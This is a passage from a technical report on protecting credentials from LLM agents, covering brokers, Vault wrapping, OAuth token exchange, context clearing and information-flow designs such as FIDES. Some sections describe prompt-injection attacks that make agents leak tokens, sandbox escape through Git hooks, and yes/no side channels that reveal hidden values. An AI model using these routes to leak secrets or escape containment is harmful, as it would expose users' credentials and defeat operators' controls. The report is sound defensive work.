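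If the broker's rule covers both the test server and the live server, the broker will add the deployment token even when the model tries to fix a failed deployment by changing the live server. The best remedy is a token that the live server rejects, which protects the server even if the broker has a fault or the token leaks. Kenney and colleagues similarly recommend separate identities for reading and writing.

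The broker can narrow the access further by checking what each request would do. For example, OpenShell can let an agent read records through a service's interface but not delete them. NVIDIA warns that OpenShell's default mode logs requests that break these rules but still forwards them. It suggests starting in this mode to find mistakes in the rules and then switching to enforcement.

Some requests are too risky for fixed rules alone. Kenney and colleagues would require a person's approval for payments, deletions, publication outside the company, bulk exports and changes to live systems. Approval works best when it covers a single action. OpenShell also requires an operator's approval before an agent contacts a new destination, but that approval lasts until someone deletes and rebuilds the sandbox, so a person who agrees to one harmless download may be allowing every later request to the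 same site.

### Credentials that come back in a response

A service can expose the credential to the agent by returning it in a response. For example, some error messages repeat the headers of the failed request, which by then contain the real credential. The response then enters the transcript as a tool output. The echo services in the Corvic experiments don't test this, because the vault wasn't supposed to send them a credential.

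The remedy is to filter responses before they reach the sandbox. A broker can search for the exact value it has just inserted, whereas a redactor has to recognise a secret from its format. Docker does this for what it calls custom secrets, an experimental feature for services that its standard setup doesn't cover. The proxy searches the response's headers and body for the original value and three encoded forms, including Base64. If a response arrives in pieces or in an encoding that the proxy doesn't support, it returns an error instead of the response.

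Docker says this filter can't guarantee secrecy. It misses a secret that a service splits across several fields, and it doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which some services use for continuous two-way communication. It also applies only when the proxy has inserted a custom secret. Masking can make a response unreadable to the program that requested it. OpenShell doesn't rewrite responses, and NVIDIA advises users to check error messages for credentials before sharing them.

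With `asm-exec`, the token can reach the agent even if the service never returns it, because the deployment program prints its own arguments. The company would need to filter that output separately or use a deployment program that doesn't print its arguments.

### Destination rules that are too broad

A sandbox needs one rule for where the agent may send data and another for where the broker may send a credential. Both can be too broad. Docker notes that its default list of allowed sites includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many Google services besides the AI ones. Even allowing a single domain can permit too much. Docker's post describes an agent that is allowed to contact `github.com` because it has to download code. A filter that checks only the domain can't distinguish that download from a public post containing the user's `.env` file.

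A broad credential rule is worse, because the broker itself delivers the secret. Docker allows patterns in the rules for custom secrets, so a company could approve every address under its own domain. If an attacker took over a forgotten server there and a planted instruction sent the agent to it, the proxy would send that server the real token. The rule should name the exact host, and the path too if possible. In OpenShell's standard GitHub settings, the token works only for `api.github.com` and `github.com`. Even if an operator lets the agent upload files to another site, OpenShell refuses any request to that site that contains the token's placeholder.

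Allowing only exact hostnames doesn't fully prevent requests to other sites, because many unrelated websites share delivery networks. In a technique called domain fronting, a connection appears to go to an allowed site, but the shared network passes the request to a different one. Vercel, a hosting company whose sandboxes include a credential broker, advises customers to allow narrow hostnames whose infrastructure serves no other sites. OpenShell requires the destination named inside the request to match the one the agent connected to, which it can check only because it decrypts the traffic. Kenney and colleagues also recommend blocking any redirect that would carry a credential to a new address.

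### Programs on the broker's machine

Everything so far assumes that the agent can't reach the broker's memory or storage. Infisical argues that putting the agent and broker in separate containers on one machine doesn't isolate them well enough. Containers share the host's kernel, so one serious kernel flaw could let the agent's code read the broker's credentials. This concern applies to OpenShell when it runs on the container programs Docker or Podman, because the supervisor and agent are in separate containers on the same machine. When OpenShell uses a virtual machine, the agent has its own kernel and the supervisor runs on the host.

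Docker's microVM provides the same separation, but the host is usually a developer's own computer, where some of the other software may accept commands from the agent. For example, Docker lets agents use local tool servers, which run on the host with the host's permissions, and tells users to treat these servers as trusted.

An agent can also escape the sandbox through the shared project folder. If it has write access, it can change a Git hook, a small script that runs automatically when the user saves a version of the code. The script runs on the host under the user's account, so it may be able to read the file or keychain that holds the credentials. Docker addresses this by giving the agent a private copy of the project and letting the user review its changes before merging. Users who share the folder directly have to check the hooks themselves, because hook changes don't appear in Git's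 normal list of changes.

Infisical recommends putting the broker on a separate host, so that a flaw in the agent's kernel or a bad script on the developer's computer doesn't expose the stored credentials. Infisical sells software for storing secrets, so it has an interest in this advice, but the reasoning is sound. The host should be close to the agent, since an agent can make hundreds of calls in a row and the delays add up. It should also accept connections only from the agent's private network. If the broker were open to the internet, anyone could use the company's credentials by sending requests through it, without having to steal them.

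## One-time reads and expiring credentials

Some programs can't work through a broker, for example because they connect to a database in a way that the broker can't rewrite. The agent's machine then has to handle a real credential, and the company can only limit how often or how long it works. People call several such limits "one-time", although they restrict different things:

| Limit | What enforces it | What it still allows |
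|---|---|---|
| One retrieval from the store | The secret store | Any number of uses of the retrieved value |
| One appearance in the context | The agent program | Use by anything else that received the value |
| One successful use | The service that accepts the credential | An attacker using it first |
| Validity for a short period | The service that accepts the credential | Any number of uses before it expires |

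A one-time read limits how often an agent can retrieve a password, but the password may still work for years. Expiry doesn't limit retrieval, so a token that expires in ten minutes may enter the context dozens of times before then.

### How Vault limits a secret to one retrieval

Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing secrets, has a feature called response wrapping. It is meant for cases where one trusted program fetches a secret and passes it to another, since every relay is a chance for the secret to leak. Suppose the company's build system fetches the deployment token for the agent's machine. Vault's *Response wrapping* describes the following sequence:

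1. The build system requests the secret and adds a time limit, such as 60 seconds, which tells Vault to wrap the response.
2. Vault creates a single-use wrapping token with that lifetime. It stores its normal response in a private compartment that only this token can open.
3. Vault returns the wrapping token, its lifetime, its creation time and the path of the original request. The secret isn't in this reply.
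4. The build system passes the wrapping token to the agent's machine.
5. The recipient looks up the wrapping token, which doesn't use it up, and checks that it is still valid and that the path is the expected one.
6. The recipient unwraps the token and receives the original response. Any second attempt fails.

Logs along the way contain only the wrapping token. If a thief opens it first, the recipient's first attempt fails, which can reveal the interception. Vault's documentation recommends an immediate alert when this happens or when an expected token never arrives. An attempt may also fail because the token expired while the recipient was starting up, but Vault's audit logs can show whether anyone opened it.

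An attacker might open the secret, wrap a copy in a new token and send that on. The path check is meant to catch this, because the new token's path usually shows that somebody wrapped the data again.

According to Vault's documentation, these checks provide "very strong assurance" that only the intended client has seen the data. That assurance covers delivery to the recipient. Vault cannot control where copies go after the recipient unwraps the secret.

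### One retrieval, 35 contexts

Suppose that in call 5 of a 40-call task, the model uses a tool that unwraps the deployment token and returns it. If the agent clears nothing, the token is in the input of calls 6 to 40, so the model receives it 35 times, not counting derived copies, even though Vault released it only once.

How much this matters depends on how long the token stays valid. Suppose that each call, including the tool it runs, takes 30 seconds, that the company issues the token just before call 6, and that the model immediately uses it to deploy the booking program.

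| | Reusable token | Ten-minute token | Single-use token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that receive the token | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Calls that receive it while it works | 35 | 20 | 1 |
| Would work for an attacker whose text arrives in call 15 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would work for an attacker whose text arrives in call 30 | Yes | No | No |
| Would work for someone who steals the transcript a day later | Yes, unless revoked | No | No |

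In general, if the agent obtains a token during call $k$ of $n$, the token lasts for time $T$ and each call takes time $d$, the number of later calls that begin with a working token in the context is

$$\min\left(n-k,\ \lceil T/d\rceil\right).$$

A faster agent therefore gets less protection from the same time limit. At ten seconds per call, the ten-minute token would work in all 35 calls.

The single-use token works best here, but only because the first deployment succeeds. If the test server is down, the token stays unused in the context until it expires. An attacker whose instructions are already in the context in call 6 could also get the model to use the token for something else.

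It is better for the deployment program to unwrap the secret itself. The model then handles only the wrapping token, and the 35 later contexts contain a token that no longer works. Even if the program prints the command it received, it reveals only the used token, provided that it doesn't also print the unwrapped secret.

### Trading a broad token for a brief one

A wrapped secret can still be a permanent password, so the company also needs a way to issue credentials that expire. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define one for OAuth, a widely used set of standards for giving a program limited access to a user's account. A program sends the user's token to an authorization server, which issues access tokens. The program can also specify which service it will contact and which permissions it needs. The server checks the request and returns a new token, normally with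 a stated lifetime. In one example, a web service exchanges a user's token for one meant for a single backend server that lasts 60 seconds.

The new token can identify both the employee and the agent acting for them, which the standard calls delegation. With impersonation, the token identifies only the employee, so the test server can't distinguish the agent from the employee. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that agents which reuse a person's token destroy accountability. With delegation, the company's records would show that the agent, not the employee, made a change.

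Short lifetimes would help with the common problem of leaked credentials that keep working. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a survey of public GitHub code that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools. Of these, 2,117 were valid. The rest may have expired, but some could have been examples that never worked.

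An exchange can still grant more access than the agent needs, because the requested permissions apply at every requested service. For example, an agent that needs to read and deploy on the test server but only read from the live server should make a separate request for each. A single request would also ask for permission to deploy on the live server.

The original token normally stays valid after the exchange. If the employee's token is also in the context, a thief can take it instead of the one-minute token. Jones and colleagues warn that if the authorization server doesn't check which program is making the request, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. Revoking the original token doesn't necessarily revoke the tokens issued from it.

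The exchange should therefore happen where the model can't read the result. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) says that the model "MUST NOT have access" to the agent's credentials or those for its tools. This was a draft, not a standard, but a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted it and has since replaced it with a successor. *AI Identity* describes vaults that either make the outside request themselves, as a broker does, or return a short-lived token for a single call.

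An expired token in a transcript could still reveal sensitive information. Many access tokens use a format that anyone can decode, and an example from Jones and colleagues contains a user's email address and a list of what the token permits. Other secrets, such as a customer's home address, don't expire.

### Tokens tied to a key

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. In a 2025 attack that Ganesan describes, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. A key-bound token is much less useful to a thief, because whoever uses it must also prove they have a private key.

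Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a common version:

1. The client, the program that requests access, creates a private key for signing and a public key that others can use to check its signatures.
2. It requests an access token and attaches a signed proof. The authorization server ties the token to the public key.
3. For each request to a service, the client signs a new proof. The proof contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
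4. The service checks that the proof is recent, matches the request and the token, and carries a signature from the right key. It can also reject an identifier that it has seen before.

The token stays reusable, but each proof can be single-use. Someone who copies only the token from the agent's transcript can't log in with it.

This protection is weaker when the agent can use the key. If the private key is in a file the agent can read, an attacker may obtain both the key and the token. The company can prevent this by keeping the key in secure hardware or in a separate program that only returns signatures. An attacker can't copy the key from there but can still get requests signed through the agent, as with Docker's handling of SSH keys.

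Fett and colleagues add that hostile code running inside a client can create proofs dated in the future and send them to the attacker for later use. A service can prevent this by requiring every proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that it supplied. With that check and a protected key, binding a credential to the key means an attacker can use the credential only while they can influence the agent.

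The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, so a proof for the test server's deployment address would be equally valid whether the request contained the new version of the booking program or a malicious one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes more generally that these tokens prove possession of a key, not that the user's task called for the action.

Ganesan also describes a 2025 case in which a malicious GitHub issue (a public report of a software problem) caused an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. The agent was using its own broad access, so limiting its token to one repository would have helped, but binding the token to a key would not.

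Ganesan proposes combining the two protections. A person signs a mandate listing the services and actions a key may be used for, and a separate program checks each request against the mandate before signing the request. The software that manages the agent's network connections supplies the destination, so the model can't misstate it. Ganesan hasn't built a full version and concedes that a manipulated agent could still misuse any service the mandate permits.

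### Retries, parallel agents and long tasks

A brief literature search found no controlled study of one-time reads in language-model agents. The closest is Kenney and colleagues' test of a vault, but their code never received a credential, so the test couldn't show what an agent does when a second read fails. The problems described here follow from how the protocols work, and how often they disrupt real agents is unknown.

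A lost response is probably the most common problem with single-use credentials. If the connection drops after Vault unwraps a secret but before the reply arrives, the wrapping token is spent, and the agent's retry fails just as it would if someone had stolen and used the token. With a single-use token for the test server, the deployment may have finished before the connection dropped, but the retry still returns an invalid token error. A model that reads only the error might request a new token and deploy again. Checking which version the server is running first would be safer. DPoP makes retrying easier because the client can sign a new proof for the same token, although the client should still check whether the first request succeeded.

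An attacker may also be able to reuse a single-use credential. A large service may run on many servers, and a server that hasn't yet received the record of the first use may accept a second. Fett and colleagues warn of this for both DPoP proofs and the one-time codes that programs exchange for tokens during an OAuth login.

Parallel agents that share a refresh token can lock each other out when they use it to get new access tokens. The IETF's 2025 security guidance for OAuth describes a protection called rotation, in which every refresh produces a new refresh token and invalidates the old one. If somebody presents the old one, the server can't determine whether a thief or the rightful owner sent it, so it revokes the active refresh token.

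The guidance doesn't cover agents, but two subagents that share a refresh token could easily set off this alarm. If one refreshes and the other then presents the old token, neither can refresh again until the company reauthorises them. A single agent could also set it off by retrying a refresh after the reply was lost.

The obvious remedy is to give each subagent its own credential. Ganesan's design does this, and limits each subagent's mandate to no more than that of the agent that started it. But the design also numbers each agent's requests to a service and treats a number that fails to increase as a sign of a copied key. Taken literally, that rule would revoke an honest agent's credential if the agent sent two requests at once and they arrived out of order.

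During a long task, a credential can expire while the agent still needs it. In the 40-call example, the ten-minute token would have just expired if the agent needed it again in call 26. Kasselman and colleagues recommend renewing credentials automatically before they expire, which the agent program can do without involving the model. Renewal keeps the task running while still limiting how long a copied token is useful. But it doesn't limit how long the agent has access unless something checks at each renewal whether the agent should continue. If renewal uses a refresh token, that token needs more protection than the ones it produces because it carries all the access the user granted.

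Vault's *Cubbyhole response wrapping* notes that a Vault token can keep reading an ordinary stored secret for as long as its policy allows. If an agent has such a token, wrapping one response doesn't stop it from reading the same secret again later, perhaps because a hostile web page told it to. The agent is limited to one read only if the wrapping token is its only way to get the secret. Similarly, a single-use deployment token doesn't limit the agent to one deployment if a tool issues a new token on request.

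The program that issues credentials therefore needs its own limit, such as one token for each deployment an employee requests. Ganesan would have a person approve each high-risk action on their own device, with a signature valid only for that action. A task with many such actions would produce many prompts, and Ganesan says user studies are needed to find out whether people read them carefully.

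## Clearing tool outputs or passing them by reference

Unlike a short-lived token, which eventually stops working, a customer's home address is still sensitive each time the agent re-sends the tool output that contains it. The agent program can avoid re-sending this data by deleting old tool outputs, masking them with a placeholder, replacing part of the transcript with a summary, or giving a subtask to a subagent. A stricter design gives the model only a name for the sensitive value.

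### Clearing in Anthropic's interface

Anthropic's *Context editing* documents a version of clearing that developers can switch on for any current Claude model. With the default settings, it works like this:

1. The agent sends its request with the full history, as usual.
2. Anthropic's server measures the prompt. If it has fewer than 100,000 tokens, nothing changes.
3. Above that limit, the server removes the oldest tool outputs and keeps the three most recent tool calls with their outputs.
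4. It replaces each removed output with a short notice, so the model can tell that something was there.
5. Claude receives the shortened context.

Developers can change the token limit and the number of recent tool calls kept, and they can exempt particular tools. The defaults are better suited to saving space than to protecting secrets. The deployment agent's short job would never reach 100,000 tokens, so the access token would stay in the context until the end. Lowering the limit alone wouldn't help, because the agent makes only two tool calls and the server keeps the last three by default.

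In a longer job, clearing would remove the contents of `deploy.env` but leave several other copies:

- The deployment command contains the token, and it is a tool call. The server keeps tool calls unless the developer changes a setting.
- The model's own messages and reasoning traces may quote the token. A separate setting clears reasoning.
- The agent's copy of the transcript doesn't change. If the agent uploads its full history with each request, Anthropic keeps receiving the token after Claude has stopped seeing it.
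- An agent with Anthropic's memory tool gets a warning before clearing starts, so that the model can save important information to files. A working access token could easily look important.

The company could instead delete the token from its own transcript, but on Anthropic's newest models, editing an earlier turn can invalidate the encrypted reasoning blocks in every later turn.

When it introduced the feature, Anthropic reported that clearing improved performance by 29% on an internal test of search tasks, or 39% when combined with the memory tool. In a 100-turn web search test, clearing reduced token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks on which they would otherwise have run out of context. Anthropic was testing its own product, on tasks where old search results quickly lose their value.

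### Summaries and fresh contexts

Anthropic's developer software can also compact a conversation. In Anthropic's example, this reduces about 100,000 tokens to two or three thousand.

Summarizing removes the tool calls and messages that clearing leaves behind, but the model decides what to keep. The default instructions are to include key outputs and task-specific details, and to include too much rather than too little. They don't mention credentials. A developer can write different instructions or use another model for the summary, but the model may not follow an instruction to omit passwords, and someone may still be able to work out omitted information from the summary.

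A subagent with a fresh context can keep the material out of the main agent's context from the start. The main agent could ask a subagent to deploy the booking program, and the subagent would read `deploy.env`, run the command and reply that the deployment worked. The main agent's context would contain the token only if the subagent included it in the reply. The token would still be in the subagent's context and transcript. This protects it from planted text that the main agent reads later, but not from planted text that the subagent reads during the deployment.

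### What deletion does to coding agents

*The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much deletion an agent can tolerate. It tested two coding agents, Mini-SWE-agent, which has only a command line, and Trae agent, which also has a file viewer and an editor. Both used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems from GitHub with hidden tests that check each fix.

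The researchers deleted reasoning, tool outputs, or both together with the tool calls. They removed between 25% and 100% of the material, either by dropping it from whole turns or by removing random tokens within each turn. A turn is one model call with its tool calls and their outputs. The deletion happened either before the next model call or after a delay that always left the last two turns intact. The study tested 42 configurations and also ran every task five times with nothing deleted for comparison, for a total of 9,400 runs.

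This table shows the number of tasks solved when the researchers deleted all of the material from every turn:

| Deleted | When | Mini-SWE-agent | Trae agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (average of five runs) | – | 72.6 | 74.6 |
| Reasoning | After two turns | 74 | 72 |
| Reasoning | Immediately | 75 | 77 |
| Tool outputs | After two turns | 69 | 70 |
| Tool outputs | Immediately | 14 | 0 |
| Both, and tool calls | After two turns | 59 | 43 |
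| Both, and tool calls | Immediately | 2 | 0 |

Timing mattered most. With the delay, 37 of the 42 results (21 configurations on two agents) showed no statistically significant loss of solved tasks, whereas 19 of 42 showed a loss without it. Mini-SWE-agent still solved 14 tasks when it never saw a tool output, which is surprising because it couldn't find out what was in a file. The model may have memorised some of the fixes, which are public. If so, the other scores are probably too high as well.

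Deleting reasoning did less damage than deleting tool outputs. With the delay, runs were significantly longer in 21 of the 28 results that involved deleting tool outputs, but in none of the 14 that involved deleting only reasoning. Trae agent solved almost as many tasks without its old tool outputs, but its typical run took 73% more turns, and 29 of its runs reached the 200-turn limit. Reasoning contains fewer tokens than tool outputs, so part of the difference may come from the amount of text removed.

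The agents failed in different ways. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues counted a run as looping if the agent repeated an identical tool call at least ten times in a row. Trae agent looped in between two and five of its 100 ordinary runs. In the eight immediate-deletion configurations where it solved fewer than 60 tasks, it looped in between 33 and 100 runs. When the researchers immediately deleted everything, Trae agent spent every run listing the same directory until it reached the limit. Mini-SWE-agent almost never looped but often finished without producing a fix.

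Partial deletion could be worse than removing whole outputs. When half of the tool output was deleted immediately, 67 of Trae agent's runs looped if random tokens were removed, but only eight did if whole outputs were removed. The researchers don't consider the reason established, but judging by the run records, it may be that a removed output left a clear notice, while the agent sometimes mistook scattered fragments for a damaged file and tried to repair it. A filter that hides secrets should therefore probably mark what it has removed.

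### Agents fetch deleted material again

An agent can open the same file again after the earlier output is deleted. Deleting tool outputs after a delay, alone or together with the agent's reasoning, raised the share of Trae agent's file reads that repeated earlier ones to as much as 7.5 times its usual level. Deleting them without a delay raised that share to as much as 10.6 times. The agents went back to deleted outputs 1.5 to five times as often as to outputs that remained.

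A deployment agent can read `deploy.env` again after its contents are cleared from the context, which puts the token back. Clearing therefore also requires restricting access to the file. Allowing only one read would block the second attempt, but the agent might then waste turns retrying or give up.

The two-turn delay is a reasonable compromise for a credential that the model needs once. In the 40-call example, the original tool output would appear in two contexts instead of 35. But agents often return to much older material. In undisturbed runs, the typical gap before a repeated read was six turns for Mini-SWE-agent and twelve for Trae agent.

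The reprocessing that follows each deletion also costs money. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues estimated the cost by pricing reused tokens at a tenth of new ones, a ratio within the range providers charge. None of the 42 delayed results was cheaper than leaving the transcript alone, and 26 were significantly more expensive. The increases ranged from 3% to almost five times the original cost. If all input tokens had been priced the same, 26 of the 42 would have looked cheaper.

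These results come from one model and from random deletion. A system that chose what to delete, or deleted in larger batches, might do better. For this reason, Anthropic lets developers set a minimum amount to clear each time.

### Passing a value by name

Deleting a tool output immediately would keep any secret in it out of the context, but the agent could then do almost nothing with the output. Passing the output by reference keeps it usable. The planning model, which chooses the tool calls, receives only a variable name. An ordinary program stores the value and inserts it into later tool calls. If a task requires summarising the value or answering a question about it, the program sends the value to an isolated model that has no tools. Simon Willison proposed this division in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern.

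CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), applies the pattern to whole programs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the planning model writes its plan in a restricted subset of Python. CaMeL checks each tool call against rules about where its data came from. The plan can't depend on what the tools return, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). A hostile email might therefore corrupt a summary, but it can't add a step that sends the user's files to a stranger.

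FIDES, a Microsoft design, lets the planning model adapt as it works. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other records who may read it. If $z$ is derived from $x$ and $y$, its label combines theirs:

$$\ell_z=\ell_x\sqcup\ell_y.$$

Data combined from two sources is untrusted if either source is untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read the result. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carl may read one file and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

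In the deployment example, suppose a tool returns the token from `deploy.env` with a label that allows only the employee and the test server to read it. FIDES would then proceed as follows:

1. The token's label is stricter than that of the current context, so FIDES stores the token and adds only a name, such as `#token_0`, to the conversation.
2. The planning model writes the deployment command with `#token_0` in it.
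3. FIDES checks that the test server may receive this value, replaces the name with the token and runs the command.
4. The deployment program prints its full command, including the token. This output was derived from the token and inherits its label, so FIDES stores it as `#deploy_0`.
5. The planning model can't read whether the deployment worked. It asks an isolated model for a yes-or-no answer about `#deploy_0`.

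Most of the earlier methods, such as SlotGuard, have to recognise the token when it reappears, so they can miss it if it has been encoded or split. Step 4 avoids this problem because FIDES hides the output based on where it came from. The labels are a simple form of lineage, a record of which items came from which. However, FIDES also hides the harmless parts of the output. The isolated model still reads the token, and if it runs on a provider's servers, the provider receives the token too.

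The planning model can also read a variable directly. The context then takes on the variable's label, and FIDES may block later tool calls. For example, once the model has read an untrusted email, it can't make a bank transfer.

### How well FIDES works

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Its 36 attacks plant instructions in emails, files and other data. Attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent without protection, 21 times against FIDES when it used variables without enforcing its rules, and never when it enforced them.

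No attacks succeeded, but the test conditions were favourable. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company would have to label its data without knowing where the attacks will come from. The researchers also created variables only for untrusted data, and handled confidentiality separately with rules about who could receive data. The test therefore shows that hiding hostile text from the planning model stops these attacks, but it didn't cover hiding a password from that model.

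The protection costs a lot of completed tasks. These are the percentages for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, when nobody was attacking:

| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent, with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Variables only, with rules | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

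Costa and colleagues say that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same rules, but it completes far fewer than an unprotected one. Some of these failures are intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. Others happened because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the advantage over the basic agent with rules rose to 16%, and using variables reduced task completion by only 6.3% when the researchers turned the rules off. Newer models may handle variables better still, but they can't complete tasks that the rules block.

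Hiding data from a model can also make it guess. In one banking task, the user wanted a new password if the account showed a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden from the model in variables, so it judged by the amounts, decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The model broke no rule, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, report that designs such as CaMeL and FIDES lose up to 30% of tasks on AgentDojo. But they argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it counts a protected agent as failing whenever it would need a person's approval, while the unprotected agent acts without any. Companies often require approval for risky actions anyway. A better measure is how many approvals each design needs, and on AgentDojo even basic label tracking reduced that number by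 a factor of up to 1.5 without losing any tasks.

The agent PRUDENTIA adds to FIDES by telling the planning model the rules. The model must justify opening a variable and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards. The model can also ask the user to approve an untrusted item once, so that a user whose email contains ten jobs approves the email instead of ten separate actions. PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks without any approvals than FIDES did, and it reduced the total number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

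A single approval is riskier, because a user who overlooks an instruction planted in the email approves that too. Kolluri and colleagues don't offer this option for releasing confidential data. The user has to approve each release, because whether it is right to share a secret depends on the situation.

### How control flow reveals a hidden value

An agent can reveal a value without printing it, because its next action may depend on that value. Suppose the deployment agent requests a new token only when the old one has expired. Anyone who can see its network traffic learns whether the token had expired, and so does the planning model if it receives the yes-or-no result of the expiry check.

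One such answer reveals little, but answers add up. Each yes or no can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so $q$ answers can distinguish up to $2^q$ values. For 20 answers, that is

$$2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576.$$

Each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the number of candidates, so twenty questions can single out one value among 1,048,576. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so twenty answers are enough to identify it, even though no tool output or message contained it. Identifying a diagnosis from a list of a thousand takes ten answers. A random token of forty letters and digits would take 239, so this kind of leak mainly threatens values that are short or easy to guess.

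Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES enforces explicit secrecy, which means the agent can't copy a secret into a place where an outsider can read it. But an outsider who sees the order of the tool calls may still learn something from the agent's decisions. The proof also doesn't cover timing or the size of network messages.

A rule called non-interference would also stop leaks through decisions. In practice, once the agent had used any tool that might read a secret, it could no longer use any tool whose effects an outsider might see. The deployment agent couldn't even search the web after opening `deploy.env`. Costa and colleagues reject the rule as too restrictive.

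A less drastic defence is to fix the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads anything. This rules out tasks in which the next step depends on what a tool returns. The FIDES researchers put 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks in this category, but 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks. Even a fixed program can behave differently depending on the data if some values cause errors. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises CaMeL's use of Python partly because Python programs rely on errors to control what happens next, which makes it difficult to give strong guarantees about information flow.

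FIDES can instead limit what the isolated model may answer. The planning model requests a yes or no, or a choice from a short list, and the software that generates the isolated model's text permits nothing else. FIDES records the type of answer in the label, so a rule can reject free text from untrusted data but accept a yes or no, which is only one bit and can hardly contain a planted instruction.

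However, these labels don't reflect how many answers have been given. Under Costa and colleagues' definition, combining two yes-or-no labels produces another yes-or-no label, so twenty answers about the same code are labeled as no more revealing than one. They note that FIDES could also check rules about the whole history of a task. Such a rule could limit the number of answers about each secret, much as Chauhan and Revankar's prototype limits the total leaked in a conversation. But a limit low enough to protect a six-digit code might also interrupt honest work that involves many small checks. The AgentDojo tests didn't include restricted answers, so the effect of these answers on task completion is unknown. Each question to the isolated model also adds a model call, which takes time and tokens.

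### Selecting the data before the task starts

A value that the agent never receives can't influence its decisions. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024), an early design from Google, applies this to assistants that deal with outsiders on a user's behalf. One model receives the user's full profile and the task, such as booking a restaurant, and selects what the task needs, perhaps a phone number and an allergy but not the rest of the medical history. A second model receives only that selection and talks to the restaurant.

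If an assistant keeps the user's whole profile in the same context as an outsider's messages, the outsider can misrepresent the situation so that sharing private data seems appropriate. AirGapAgent addresses this by hiding the outsider's messages from the model that selects which data to share, and by letting only the user change the task. In tests with Google's Gemini Ultra, a single misleading message reduced the share of private data that an ordinary assistant protected from 94% to 45%. AirGapAgent protected 97% under the same attack, with a small loss of usefulness.

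Bagdasarian and colleagues used synthetic profiles and conversations with one question and one answer. Their method also requires knowing at the start what the task will involve. If a restaurant had a good reason to ask for something unexpected, the assistant would have to go back to the user. Making the selection would be harder still for a coding agent, which often can't tell which files matter until it has read some of them.

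### How little isolation current agents have

Few of these ideas had reached the popular agents that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined in May 2026. An operating system gives each program its own memory, so a text editor can't read a banking program's memory. The researchers found no similar separation in OpenClaw or three related agents: IronClaw, which emphasises security; Nanobot, which has a deliberately small codebase; and NemoClaw, NVIDIA's protective wrapper around OpenClaw. In all four, tools that ran one after another shared a single context, so each tool's output could influence the next tool call. Earlier material disappeared only as a side effect of the agent summarising a long conversation.

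The researchers tried 16 attacks with mostly default or recommended settings. They monitored each machine from its operating system to check whether an attack had reached its goal. OpenClaw was vulnerable to all 16, NemoClaw to eleven, and IronClaw and Nanobot to seven each, although several attacks didn't apply to IronClaw. These five are the most relevant to withheld data:

| Attacker's goal | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
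|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read another user's data | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Read another skill's private log | Succeeded | Not applicable | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Write to the agent's memory | Succeeded | Not applicable | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Collect stored credentials | Succeeded | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Send messages to outsiders | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |

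An attack counted as successful if it worked once in three attempts, so the table doesn't show how often each would work. The main tests used one open model from the Qwen family. The researchers repeated them on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, and most attacks still worked, some after changes to the wording. With GPT-5.5, the attack to obtain another user's data did not succeed within the test's budget.

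NemoClaw's results show the limits of a sandbox. The sandbox kept the attacker away from stored credentials, but one skill could still read another's private log, so any token a skill had printed there would be exposed.

Pirch and colleagues recommend giving each tool call only the data it needs, labelling data with its source, or running each skill in a fresh context with narrow permissions. They consider these measures feasible but didn't build them. FIDES gives some idea of how much such measures would likely hinder agents. The effect would be greatest for agents that must read one tool's output before choosing the next tool.

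## Keeping or dropping earlier reasoning

An agent that started every tool call with a fresh context would lose the model's earlier reasoning traces along with the old tool outputs. Providers have separate rules for reasoning traces. A trace may contain a password the model quoted while planning, but it may also contain the plan, so dropping it can remove a secret, make the agent perform worse, or both.

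### When a model receives its reasoning again

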